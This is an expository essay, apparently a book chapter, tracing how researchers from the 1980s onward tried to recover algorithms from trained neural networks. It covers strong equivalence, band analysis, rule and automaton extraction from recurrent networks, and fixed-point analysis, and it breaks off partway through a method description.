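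Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, argues that psychologists will prefer a theory in which reaction times follow from the number of operations to one that calculates them from an equation. This excludes a model that merely prints out the right times. But it doesn't decide between Anderson's two accounts, because each takes twelve steps. To choose between them, we would need to know which operations the mind can carry out in a single step.

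### Strong equivalence

Pylyshyn calls the basic operations and resources available to a mind its functional architecture. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, as the two procedures for 2x + 2 do. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. He thinks we can't say what counts as the same algorithm until we have settled which operations are basic.

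Looking up an entry in a table illustrates this. Some computers can fetch an entry directly by its name, so a lookup takes roughly the same number of steps however long the table is. A Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that works on a tape, can imitate each step of that procedure. But it has to move along the tape to find anything, so the number of steps grows with the square of the number of entries. Pylyshyn therefore compares algorithms by how the number of steps changes with the input, not by their absolute speed, which depends on the hardware. He regards a match in this pattern as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

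Relative complexity evidence shows how the work grows as a problem gets larger, and Sternberg's line is an example. In a simpler example from LibreTexts, a calculator takes longer to compute 9 × 2 than 9 × 1, and longer again by the same amount to compute 9 × 3, so it may be multiplying by adding nines.

Researchers can also look for intermediate states. Newell and Simon did this by asking the student to think aloud, and he mentioned the letter he would lose. Pylyshyn warns that people sometimes invent their reasons afterwards and often leave out steps, so a gap in what they say doesn't show that nothing happened. Some researchers have supplemented what people say with video of hand movements or records of where they look.

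Errors are the third kind of evidence. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described BUGGY, a model that explains children's subtraction errors by faulty rules they apply consistently. One rule is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column. Another is to borrow ten but forget to reduce the next column. Both rules give 45 for 52 − 17, instead of 35. For 52 − 18, however, the first gives 46 and the second gives 44, so a teacher who suspects these two rules can tell them apart with one more problem. Two children who always answer correctly might also use different methods, but their answers would not show it.

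Pylyshyn stresses that such evidence can show that an operation contains smaller steps but cannot show that it is basic, because someone may think of a cleverer experiment. He adds another test, which is that a basic operation should not change in ways that only the person's beliefs or desires can explain. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for instance, two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the process responsible is a candidate for the architecture. He admits that this test and the one based on complexity might not pick out the same operations.

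### Why building is easier than analysing

In his book *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg claimed that it is easier to invent a device than to work out how an existing one works. One of his imaginary vehicles has a light sensor and a motor on each side, and each sensor makes the motor it is wired to run faster when it receives more light. If each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side, the motor nearer a lamp runs faster and the vehicle turns away. If the wires cross, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it approaches. Someone who saw only the movements might call the first version timid and the second aggressive. Braitenberg thought that observers generally overestimate how complicated the mechanism inside is.

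The builder needs only one design that works, but the analyst has to rule out every other design that would behave the same way, and box B shows that this can be impossible from outside. Braitenberg thought analysis would be harder even without this problem, because an analyst has to search for an explanation, while a builder just follows the consequences of a design. Trained neural networks don't fit this distinction neatly, since even the people who build them have to analyse the result.

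Opening Moore's boxes would show which of them has four states, but looking inside the brains of Sternberg's students is harder. Their response times are evidence against a search that stops at a match and against comparisons that run independently, but fit both a serial search of the whole list and a parallel search with a shared capacity. Townsend's experiments can help to choose between these two, but they typically depend on the assumption that making one comparison harder does not directly affect the others. Without that assumption, researchers would have to look inside the brain to decide.

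## 1986 to 1996: opening the first trained networks

Researchers can record everything that happens inside an artificial network, which they could not do with Sternberg's students as they searched their memories. Until the mid-1980s these recordings seldom taught researchers much, because they had usually chosen the important patterns themselves. For example, a network that learned something about cats would partly apply it to dogs because a researcher had given "cat" and "dog" similar patterns of activation. With backpropagation, training determined the roles of the hidden units, so researchers had to investigate what those roles were.

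### A network that learned two family trees

Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) describes an early investigation of this kind. Hinton drew two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. The network had to answer questions such as "Who are Colin's aunts?", using twelve relationships such as "father" and "niece". Hinton trained it on 100 of the 104 possible questions and held out the other four.

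The network had an input unit for each of the 24 people and each of the twelve relationships. To ask about Colin's aunts, Hinton turned on the units for "Colin" and "aunt". The people's units fed six hidden units, and the relationships' units fed another six. Both groups fed a layer of twelve, which fed a layer of six, which fed 24 output units, one for each person. The correct output turned on only the units for Margaret and Jennifer. Colin's input unit was no more similar to his sister's than to a stranger's, so the input contained no information about who was related to whom.

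After 1,500 passes through the 100 questions, the network answered all of them correctly. Hinton then examined the weights from the person units to the first six hidden units. Only one person unit is on at a time, so its weight to a hidden unit shows how that hidden unit responds to that person. Hinton had shrunk every weight by 0.2% after each update, so only weights that helped reduce the error stayed large.

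One hidden unit mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Nobody had given the network these categories. Most of the units ignored nationality, so Colin and his Italian counterpart had very similar patterns, and what the network learned from one tree could carry over to the other.

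None of the six units for people encoded the person's sex. Hinton's explanation is that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since anyone's aunt is a woman. One of the six units for relationships did encode the sex of the answer. The first person's sex would have mattered if he had included a relationship such as "spouse". Someone who guessed the network's categories from their own idea of a family would have wrongly expected the units for people to encode sex.

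With such categories, a few general rules, which Hinton called micro-inferences, can answer many questions. For example, "third generation" and "aunt" together imply that the answer is in the second generation. With similar rules for nationality and sex, the network could narrow Colin's aunts down to Margaret, Victoria and Jennifer. But Victoria is his mother, so the network would need another rule to exclude her. Hinton had found some of the network's representations, but he did not trace which rules the middle layer of twelve units had learned, so he had not recovered its algorithm.

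He trained the network twice, from different random weights, and each time tested it on the four remaining questions. It got all four right the first time and three the second. An answer counted as right only if the correct people's output units were above 0.5 and everyone else's were below it, so luck is unlikely to explain these results. The network also could not have relied on which names had gone together in training, because the people in these questions had appeared there only with other answers. It must have learned something about how the families were organised, although four questions are a small test.

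### Whether an unexplained network is a theory

Few networks were this easy to read. In 1989 Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky, both connectionists (people who model the mind with such networks), wrote that anyone who opens up a network or a brain sees only "a big pile of goo".

In *Networks and Theories*, McCloskey (1991) argued that connectionist networks are neither theories of human cognition nor simulations of such theories, though they may help people develop theories. Researchers rarely understood how their networks worked, and a network that reads words aloud does not explain how people read if nobody can explain how the network does it.

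Green later illustrated the problem in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* with an imaginary historian who trains a network to simulate revolutions. The inputs describe conditions such as the economy and public morale, the outputs describe what happened, and 72 hidden units lie between them. The simulation works very well, but the historian has learned very little about revolutions. A traditional grammar program has a rule that attaches nouns to noun phrases because the sentences come out wrong without it. But there may be no particular reason why a network has unit 123, in which case the network would probably work just as well without it.

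Mark Seidenberg accepted part of the complaint, writing that if the purpose of a model is to clarify existing theoretical ideas, connectionist models do the opposite. But *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (Seidenberg, 1993) argued that connectionism could also supply a small set of general principles that apply in many domains. These principles are the theory. A psychologist combines them with facts about a particular task, such as the spelling of English, and uses a network to work out what behaviour should follow. Seidenberg called such a theory explanatory, in contrast to a descriptive theory built around one set of experimental results.

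His main example was a network for reading aloud that he and James McClelland had described in 1989. The usual theory was that people use spelling rules to read invented words such as "slint" and look up exceptions such as "yacht" in a mental dictionary. Seidenberg and McClelland proposed that a single process, with no dictionary, handles both.

Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, defends Seidenberg's approach against Green by arguing that scientists, not models, put forward theories. He cites work by David Plaut and Tim Shallice on deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people misread words as others that look similar or have related meanings. Plaut and Shallice varied the design of a network that, when damaged, made the same kinds of error. Most of the changes made surprisingly little difference. The important feature was that activations in every version settled into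 a stable pattern for each familiar meaning. This shared property is a good answer to the question about unit 123, because it explains the errors without anyone having to justify each unit.

Seidenberg still needed to know what was inside his network, because whether it read by a single process depended on what training had produced. Coltheart, in *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, distinguishes a network's layers and connections, which its designer chooses, from its functional architecture, the way it actually does the task. Backpropagation might turn some hidden units into a dictionary and others into spelling rules without the designer noticing. Plaut and McClelland looked for this in a later reading network and found no hidden units that specialised in exceptions. Coltheart objected that the network couldn't have given each exception its own unit, because it had only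 100 hidden units and its roughly 3,000 training words included about 700 exceptions. With more units, the result might have been different.

### Whether to expect symbols inside

Connectionists and their critics also disagreed about what an analyst should expect to find. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can think one thought can also think related ones, so someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Their explanation was that thoughts are built from reusable parts, as sentences are built from words. They concluded that if the brain is a connectionist network, it must be one that implements a symbol-processing machine. They compared this to the VAX, a computer of the time, which is electrically a network of elements that switch when their input crosses a threshold, but which processes information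 by manipulating symbols.

On their view, an analyst need not find any rules written down, because a machine's rules can be wired in, but the data that the rules work on must be explicit. A program that parses English, for instance, has to represent the structure of each sentence, whether or not it stores a list of grammatical rules.

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) suggested that where a traditional program uses one symbol, a network uses the activations of many units, which he called subsymbols. He did not expect to find symbols in individual units. A single step in the program, such as fetching something from memory, becomes a large number of small calculations in the network. Described at a higher level, the network may still seem to follow rules, but it will sometimes depart from them because it does not work by reading and applying rules.

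Finding that a rule fits a network's behaviour therefore does not decide between them. They disagree about whether the network contains separate parts corresponding to the symbols in the rule, and whether it combines those parts as a symbol-processing machine would. To make progress on these questions, researchers had to examine the inside of a network.

### Band analysis in five steps

Michael Dawson's group at the University of Alberta tried to recover algorithms from trained networks with a method described in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* (Berkeley, Dawson, Medler and colleagues, 1995). They used networks made of what they called value units. A standard unit's activation rises steadily as its total input rises, but a value unit's activation follows a bell-shaped curve, peaking at one particular total and falling off on both sides.

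Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, sets out the method as follows.

1. Train a network of value units on the task.
2. Freeze the weights, present every training example again, and record the activation of each hidden unit.
3. Draw a plot for each hidden unit with one dot per example. The dot's horizontal position is the activation. Its vertical position is random and only keeps the dots from covering one another.
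4. Look for bands, which are clusters of dots with gaps between them.
5. For each band, find the features that all its examples share. Berkeley calls these definite features.

A definite feature can be an input that has the same value throughout the band, or a pair of inputs that always match or always differ. Suppose a band contains only three examples, with the input patterns 1010, 1100 and 1011. The band has two definite features: the first input is always 1, and the second and third inputs always differ. The fourth input is not part of any definite feature, because its value varies and it has no fixed relation to the other inputs.

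### The logic network

One of the group's networks judged short arguments from a set of 576 problems devised by William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen. Each problem has two premises and a conclusion. The first premise joins two letters with "if ... then", "or" or "not both ... and", and any letter may be negated. The network had to identify the kind of argument and decide whether it was valid. It had 14 input units, 10 hidden units and 3 output units.

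Hidden unit 8 had three clear bands with 192 problems in each.

| Band of unit 8 | Average activation | Two of the inputs | What all 192 problems share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0 and 1 | The first premise uses "or" |
| B | 0.11 | 1 and 1 | The first premise uses "if ... then" |
| C | 0.82 | 1 and 0 | The first premise uses "not both ... and" |

This result is about as clean as it could be, but it is not very surprising. In *Connectionism Reconsidered*, Berkeley points out that we could have predicted the network would have to distinguish the connectives, because the validity of an argument depends on them.

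Most of the other units were harder to label. For example, unit 3 was close to zero for 456 problems that had no definite features in common. Its highest band contained 86 problems in which the first letter of the first premise matched the letter in the conclusion, and the second letter of the first premise matched the letter in the second premise. The 12 problems in another band also met conditions about the connective and about which letters were negated.

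The group also looked at which bands occurred together. Every valid modus ponens problem ("If A then B; A; therefore B") put unit 8 in its "if ... then" band, units 2 and 7 in their second bands, and the other seven units in their lowest bands. Berkeley compared the definite features of these bands with the rule in logic textbooks.

| Condition for a valid modus ponens | Textbook rule | Network's rule |
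|---|---|---|
| The connective is "if ... then" | yes | yes |
| The "if" part and the second premise have the same letter | yes | yes |
| They are both negated or both not negated | yes | yes |
| The "then" part and the conclusion have the same letter | yes | yes |
| They are both negated or both not negated | yes | no |

Berkeley attributes the omission to the limited range of the training problems, which never required the last condition. If his description is right, the network may well accept "If A then B; A; therefore not B". It scored perfectly on its training problems without having learned modus ponens, and the analysis identified the missing condition. An account of a network's steps can therefore be more useful than its score.

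Berkeley thought the bands made networks look more symbolic than people had supposed, since a band of unit 8 stands for a connective much as a symbol does. Dawson, Medler and Berkeley (1997), in *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations*, agreed that a network's internal structure can look very much like that of a traditional theory, but argued that what they had found inside could be a cognitive theory in its own right, not just a new way of implementing an old one.

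### Intersecting vague clues

Dawson later disputed Berkeley's symbolic reading. In *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, Piercey and Dawson (1999) trained a network of value units with only six hidden units on a larger version of Hinton's task, which had six families and 312 questions. Two hidden units identified the family, and the bands of the other four mostly corresponded to broad groups of questions.

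When the network has to name Victoria's father, for example, those four units narrow down the answer as follows.

| Hidden unit | Questions in the same band |
|---|---|
| 1 | Half of all the questions, none of which asks for an aunt or uncle |
| 2 | Who is Victoria's mother or father? |
| 3 | Who is the parent or spouse of certain people, including Victoria? |
| 5 | Any question that asks for a male relative |

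Only Christopher fits all four descriptions. Changing the question to who Victoria's mother is moves unit 5 to a different band, leaves the other units in the same bands, and changes the answer to Penelope. Piercey and Dawson call this coarse coding, because each unit provides only a vague clue and the network combines the clues to get a precise answer. They conclude that Smolensky's description fits. Even where a band has a simple label, the output units add up weighted activations rather than combining symbols the way a sentence combines words.

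They are right that a label for a band does not show how the network uses it, but their own explanation has the same problem. The clues from units 2 and 5 are enough to identify Victoria's father, so the table does not show whether units 1 and 3 contribute to this answer.

### The mushroom network

The group's fullest account of an algorithm came from a network that sorted mushrooms. Dawson and Medler (1996) offered this account in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning* as a response to McCloskey and to the remark about goo. The data described 8,124 hypothetical mushrooms from 23 species, listing 21 features for each, such as odour, gill spacing and spore colour. Of these, 4,208 were edible, and the other 3,916 were poisonous or not known to be safe.

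The network had four hidden units, numbered 0 to 3, and one output unit, all of them value units. It was trained to output 1 for an edible mushroom and 0 for any other. After 108 sweeps through the data, it classified every mushroom correctly.

Dawson and Medler then worked out what each hidden unit responded to. Unit 1 was active for mushrooms with a foul smell, which are all inedible. Unit 3 was active for another group of inedible mushrooms, which shared features such as close gill spacing and a white veil. The high bands of unit 0 contained edible mushrooms. Some smelled of almond or anise, and others had no smell but passed every other test for being edible. A lower band contained mushrooms almost identical to the odourless ones but with bruises, which made them inedible.

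Unit 2 responded to groups of similar mushrooms, most of which had one ring, gills not attached to the stalk, and no bruises. It did not separate edible from inedible mushrooms. One of its bands contained both inedible mushrooms, which smelled foul or musty, and edible ones, which smelled of almond or anise.

The edible mushrooms produced only four combinations of bands. The letters run from A, the lowest band of each unit, upwards.

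| Unit 0 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Number of edible mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | 4,064 |
| C | A | H | A | 48 |
| D | A | J | A | 48 |
| D | A | K | A | 48 |

The first row covers 96.6% of the edible mushrooms. They leave all four hidden units close to zero, and the network accepts them because it has detected no sign that they are inedible. The other 144 edible mushrooms activate unit 2, which also responds to some inedible ones. The network accepts these 144 only because they also activate unit 0.

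The output unit's bell-shaped curve helps explain these rules. Dawson and Medler fixed its bias at zero, so the curve peaks at a total input of zero. When all the hidden units are near zero, so is the total, and the output is close to 1, the code for "edible". If only unit 2 is active, it pushes the total away from zero and the output drops. Unit 0 can then bring the total back to zero if its weight has the opposite sign. The network would accept an almond-scented mushroom that activates both units but reject a musty one that activates only unit 2.

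The network therefore accepts mushrooms by default partly because of how Dawson and Medler set up the task. If they had used 1 for "inedible", it would have classified a mushroom as inedible when all four hidden units were near zero. The default is also dangerous in a way that the network's perfect score does not reveal. A poisonous species unlike any in the data might leave all four units near zero, and the network would classify it as edible.

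Dawson and Medler also give a procedure of five questions that sorts these mushrooms correctly. The network computes the same function on the 8,124 examples, but it does not apply the questions in sequence. In Pylyshyn's terms, the two are weakly equivalent. Establishing that they are not strongly equivalent required analyzing the hidden units.

### Limits of the method

Band analysis works best on the value-unit networks that its inventors designed. Berkeley and colleagues found that standard units, whose activation rises with their input, did not typically form bands. Most trained networks of the time used standard units, including the ones that had provoked the argument about goo. A psychologist who wanted to use band analysis on an existing model of reading would have had to retrain it with value units, and the new network might have processed words differently.

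The networks were also tiny. With four hidden units, all the edible mushrooms fell into four combinations of bands. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of units. Ten units with three bands each allow 59,049, and a larger network might produce a different combination for almost every example. The list of rules would then be about as long as the list of examples and would explain nothing.

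A more basic weakness is that the evidence is correlational. Definite features are whatever the examples in a band have in common. If a band contains only variants of one species, every fixed trait of that species will be a definite feature, even if the unit responds only to the smell. Dawson and Medler's description of one band of unit 2 includes the gills, the stalk above and below the ring, the veil, the ring, the smell, the spores and the habitat, but the unit may well not respond to most of these.

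A band of activations may also have no effect on the rest of the network. Unit 8 of the logic network has an average activation of 0.03 for "or" and 0.11 for "if ... then". An analyst can easily tell these apart on a plot, but the output units can use the difference only if their weights from unit 8 are large enough. If the weights are too small, the unit carries information about the connective but doesn't represent it.

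In networks this small, the group could have checked the rule by changing an activation and seeing whether the output changed as predicted. Piercey and Dawson discussed a similar test, removing one of the two units that identify the family, but only as a hypothetical example. They reasoned that the other unit would not be enough to name the family correctly, even though its band had a label such as "Family 5". Such interventions became a central test of proposed algorithms only in the 2020s, long after other researchers had begun to extract state machines from networks that read one symbol at a time.

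## 1989 to 2018: extracting rules and state machines

Dawson's group could plot a hidden unit's bands automatically but still had to work out the rule from them. In the same years, other researchers wrote procedures that extract an explicit rule or state machine from a trained network.

### Reading a rule off a unit's weights

An n-of-m rule lists m conditions and is true when at least n of them hold. For example, "at least 2 of A, B and C" is a majority vote. With n = 1 the rule means "or", and with n = m it means "and". These rules suit standard units because those units switch on when their total input is high enough.

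In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer find a unit's rule by comparing its weights with the ideal weights for each candidate rule. Suppose the inputs are 0 or 1, and a unit has weights of 5.2, 4.9, 0.1 and 5.0 and adds a constant of −7.4 to the total. The ideal weights for "at least 2 of inputs 1, 2 and 4" are p, p, 0 and p, with a constant of −1.5p, because the total is then positive only if two or more of those inputs are on. With p = 5 the match is almost exact, so this is the unit's rule.

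One of their networks had to pick out imaginary robots with exactly two of six attributes, such as a round head or a red jacket. According to the extracted rules, one of its two hidden units turned on when a robot had at least two of the attributes, the other turned on when it had at least three, and the output unit turned on when the first was on and the second was off. Both the network and these rules classified all 432 test cases correctly. The method did less well on a network that recognised a type of DNA sequence, where the extracted rule was short and readable but left out part of what the network did. The network got 94.2% of new cases right and the rule got 87.6%.

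### From hidden activations to a state machine

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It computes its new hidden activations from the next symbol and its previous hidden activations, which are its only memory of earlier symbols. Moore's machines work the same way but have a fixed number of states, whereas a recurrent network's state is a list of numbers that can vary continuously. In 1989 Axel Cleeremans, David Servan-Schreiber and James McClelland were among the first to look for finite automata inside these networks.

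Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the following procedure.

1. Divide each hidden unit's range into q equal intervals. With N units, this cuts the space of possible states into q^N cells.
2. Start from the network's initial state, try each symbol, and record which cell it leads to.
3. Do the same from every newly reached cell, using the first state that landed there, until no new cells turn up.
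4. Treat each cell as one state of an automaton, which accepts or rejects according to the network's output there.
5. Minimise the automaton by merging any states that no further input could tell apart.

Suppose a network with three hidden units has learned to accept any string of a's and b's that doesn't contain aaa. With q = 2, each unit is either low or high, which makes eight cells. The search might reach six of them.

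| Cell | Hidden units | After a | After b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | low, low, low | 2 | 3 | accept |
| 2 | high, low, low | 4 | 3 | accept |
| 3 | low, low, high | 2 | 3 | accept |
| 4 | high, high, low | 5 | 3 | accept |
| 5 | high, high, high | 5 | 6 | reject |
| 6 | low, high, high | 5 | 6 | reject |

We can merge cells 5 and 6, because both reject and nothing leads out of them, and cells 1 and 3, because both accept and lead to the same places. Cells 2 and 4 must stay separate because cell 2 is two a's away from rejection and cell 4 is only one away. The four remaining states record whether the string so far ends in no a's, one a or two a's, or already contains aaa.

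Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried an early version of this on a language they did not know. A program generated a random ten-state automaton and used it to label 1,000 strings, on which they trained networks. Different values of q gave different machines, usually with more than 100 states. But the same ten-state machine appeared repeatedly in two networks of different sizes, so they chose it as their guess. They then checked it against the original automaton and found that it was correct.

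Every network made a few mistakes, usually on less than 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, while the extracted machine made none. Giles and colleagues counted this as a success, and it is one if the aim is to learn the language. But the machine describes the network slightly inaccurately, because the network's mistakes are part of what it computes.

### Kolen's objections

The procedure's third step assumes that all the states in a cell will behave alike from then on. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that this can easily be false. In automata theory, two states are equivalent only if they give the same outputs for every possible future input, and states that are close together may not.

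In some systems, nearby states move apart exponentially. One of Kolen's examples is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops anything before the decimal point. Suppose the output is "low" for numbers below 0.5 and "high" otherwise, and two starting points are 0.001 apart.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
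| Second number | 0.301 | 0.602 | 0.204 | 0.408 | 0.816 | 0.632 | 0.264 | 0.528 |

The outputs match until step 7, when the first is low and the second is high. Starting the numbers half as far apart would delay this difference by only about one step. Smaller cells therefore do not solve the problem, because some states in any cell will eventually produce different outputs.

Kolen showed that a network with three hidden units can also behave like this. He followed 1,000 starting states, all within 0.01 of the same point. At step 10 they all gave the same output. By step 17 they no longer did, and by step 50 they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. An analyst who recorded every transition would see one cell leading to several others, as if the network were choosing at random. The procedure above misses this because it follows only one state from each cell.

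Kolen's other objection is that the result depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries. For example, an observer might watch a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel and, at regular intervals, write r if the dot is on the right and l if it is on the left. If the wheel turns 36 degrees between observations, the record will be five r's, five l's, five r's and so on. At other speeds, the runs of r's and l's may differ in length by one. If we collect the records of many wheels turning at different speeds, we get a language in which every sentence is a run of r's followed by a run of l's of about the same length.

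No finite automaton can recognise this language, because it would have to store the number of r's, which has no limit. A machine with a stack can recognise it by adding an item for each r and removing one for each l. The languages such machines can recognise are called context-free.

If the observer divides the same wheels into three regions and writes r, c or l, each sentence has three runs of about the same length. One stack is no longer enough, since checking the c's against the r's uses up the items needed to check the l's. The language is now context-sensitive, so recognising it takes a more powerful kind of machine, even though the wheels have not changed.

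In *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, Kolen and Pollack (1993) concluded that questions about the contents of the mind's program are "fundamentally flawed". Putnam had argued that any open physical system can be interpreted as any finite automaton, and the philosopher John Searle had joked that the wall behind him must be running the word processor WordStar. Kolen and Pollack added that even the type of machine needed to describe a system depends on the observer.

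I think the wheel supports less than this.

With two regions, one wheel at a constant speed produces at most three different sentences, so a finite automaton could describe it. The unlimited languages come from a collection of wheels, although Kolen and Pollack also describe a single system with a drifting speed that produces both languages. More importantly, a wheel has no output of its own, so the observer has to invent the symbols. A network trained to accept or reject strings has an output, and the strings it accepts do not depend on how anyone divides up its hidden activations. If some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings, there is only one smallest automaton that does. So although Kolen's argument shows that a list of a trained network's internal states may depend as much on the analyst's boundaries as on the network, it does not justify reading any machine we like into the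 network.

Kolen did not object to extracting an automaton and then discarding the network. That was acceptable for Giles and colleagues, who wanted to identify the language, but not for a cognitive scientist who wants to know how the network works.

### Testing whether a network has finitely many states

Kolen's first objection applies only to some networks, and Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, looked for a way to tell which. They cite a result by Mike Casey that if a network robustly behaves like a finite automaton, the cell method will find that automaton once the cells are small enough. They therefore extracted machines from networks with two hidden units, first dividing each unit's range into 200 parts and then into 500. The network is probably a finite automaton if the machine stays the same size, and probably isn't if the machine grows rapidly.

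One of their networks learned the language from the worked example, with 0 and 1 in place of a and b. After 371 passes through the training strings, it classified all of them correctly, but the analysis produced machines with up to 2,564 states. The next pass moved the weights by a total distance of only 0.004, and the analysis then produced the correct four-state machine. Networks trained on three other languages never settled into finite automata, even after 10,000 passes. Classifying the training strings correctly therefore did not guarantee that there was a small automaton to find.

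Das and Mozer tried to avoid the problem in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* by adding a component that pulls the hidden activations towards a small set of points during training. Their networks made fewer mistakes on new strings, but the method builds discrete states into a network, so it does not help with one that is already trained. Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, accepted the apparent randomness and extracted machines with probabilistic transitions. This worked even on a chaotic system.

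The analyst's settings still affected the results. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) describes running the extraction 130 times for each network and language to reduce the influence of the starting state and the number of clusters.

### Using the network as a teacher

Cells also become impractical in larger networks. With q = 2, eight hidden units give 256 cells, but fifty give more than a quadrillion. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) instead used L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning automata.

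L\* needs a teacher that can say whether a given string is in the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it is not correct, the teacher must supply a string that the automaton gets wrong. For the language of strings without aaa, L\* first finds that the empty string, a and b are all acceptable, and proposes a single state that accepts everything. The teacher returns aaa, which is not in the language. L\* then tests strings made by adding endings of aaa to various beginnings.

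| Beginning | Add nothing | Add a | Add aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty), b, ab, aab | accept | accept | accept |
| a | accept | accept | reject |
| aa | accept | reject | reject |
| aaa, aaab | reject | reject | reject |

Beginnings with the same row lead to the same state, so there are four states, the same four that came from the cells. L\* separates two states only if some ending produces different answers from them, which is how Kolen had insisted that states be defined.

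Running the network on a string answers the first kind of question, but the second is much harder because it covers infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues do use cells to look for mistakes, but they start with a single cell and split it only when necessary. Suppose aa and b land in the same cell, while the proposed automaton puts them in different states. The automaton must then classify the two strings differently once some ending, such as a, is added to both, so the program runs the network on aaa and ba. If the network's answer differs from the automaton's for either string, that string is a new counterexample for L\*. If both answers match, the cell contains states that behave differently, and the program splits it.

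Every state and every split in the final automaton is therefore justified by a string that the network has processed. This is a good reply to the complaint that the analyst's boundaries create the states. However, if the network is not a finite automaton, L\* will keep adding states until time runs out. The program may also stop too early if the cells are too coarse to reveal a remaining mistake.

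The method worked very well on networks that had learned a simple language. It recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated languages, it produced an automaton for exactly the language the network was supposed to learn. When Weiss and colleagues tried Omlin and Giles's cell method, it did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

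The method also revealed networks that had not learned what their scores suggested. Each network in the following table had scored 100% on at least 20,000 training strings and on 2,000 test strings.

| Intended language | String the network wrongly accepts | States in the last automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 25.net | 134 |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them | aca11 | 118 |
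| Simple lists in square brackets | [0,F | 441 |

For the digits, L\* proposed the intended automaton after 9.5 seconds. That automaton and the network would have agreed on all 2,000 test strings, and most people would have stopped there. The program searched for another 85 seconds and found that the network accepts aca11, which doesn't contain a 2, 3, 4 or 5. For the email network, testing random strings for 400 seconds found no mistakes. The 134-state automaton for that network did little better than chance on the training strings, so the method showed that the obvious description was wrong but didn't find a better one.

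### What matching behaviour leaves open

Even an automaton that matched a network's output on every string would show little about the network's parts. Matching outputs are enough to guarantee that each state the network can reach corresponds to one state of the smallest automaton, and that the transitions match. The same correspondence holds between Moore's box B, which counts to four, and the two-state machine that behaves like it. The automaton does not show whether the network tracks recent a's with one hidden unit or fifty, or what arithmetic updates that information. Minimising also discards distinctions that the network may make, such as the one between cells 1 and 3. In Pylyshyn's terms, the evidence establishes weak equivalence at most.

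In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) used more information from inside the network. They started with a tree that had a separate state for every prefix of every sampled string, then merged two states only if the network gave the same answer for both and its hidden activations were also very similar. This method recovered faithful automata for all seven standard languages. Continuing to train a network after it had learned its language compressed its hidden states and made the automaton easier to extract. Similar activations are better evidence of how the network works than matching answers alone, but Merrill and Tsilivis did not test the effect of altering the activations.

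Researchers have also used extracted automata to check networks, as in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018). Extraction is harder for current language models because a transformer processes all the symbols of a text together and has no state that it updates after each one. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) instead use the final vector from which the transformer classifies a string. They treat the change in this vector when the string gets one symbol longer as a transition, and then apply L\*. They call these transitions a "simulation" because the transformer computes each vector afresh. The resulting automaton can summarise which strings a transformer accepts, but recovering the transformer's own steps requires other methods, such as translating its weights into a program. For recurrent networks, some researchers stopped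 dividing the state into cells and studied how it moves and where it settles.

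## 2013 to 2021: dynamical descriptions and doubts about short algorithms

The state of a recurrent network with 1,000 hidden units is a list of 1,000 activations, or a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. The point moves as the network runs. Omlin and Giles divided smaller spaces into cells, but this is impractical for a space this large. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, instead looked for places where the point hardly moves and tried to work out the network's computation from those.

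### Finding where a network stands still

In their networks, each activation xᵢ changes continuously at the rate

−xᵢ + Σ Jᵢₖ tanh(xₖ) + Σ Bᵢₖ uₖ.

The activation decays towards zero while the other units raise or lower it through the weights J, and the inputs u do so through the weights B. The function tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. F(x) is the list of all the units' rates of change when the network is in state x.

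A fixed point is a state where F(x) = 0, so the network stays there. If nearby states all move towards it, it is an attractor. A saddle draws nearby states in along some directions and sends them away along others, like a mountain pass from which a ball can roll into either of two valleys. Attractors are easy to find, because the network usually ends up in one. Saddles are harder, since the network passes them without stopping. Sussillo and Barak therefore defined

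q(x) = ½|F(x)|²,

which is zero at every kind of fixed point and small wherever the network moves slowly. Their method has four steps.

1. Run the trained network on its task and save some of the states it passes through.
2. Starting from each saved state, keep the weights fixed and adjust the state to make q as small as possible.
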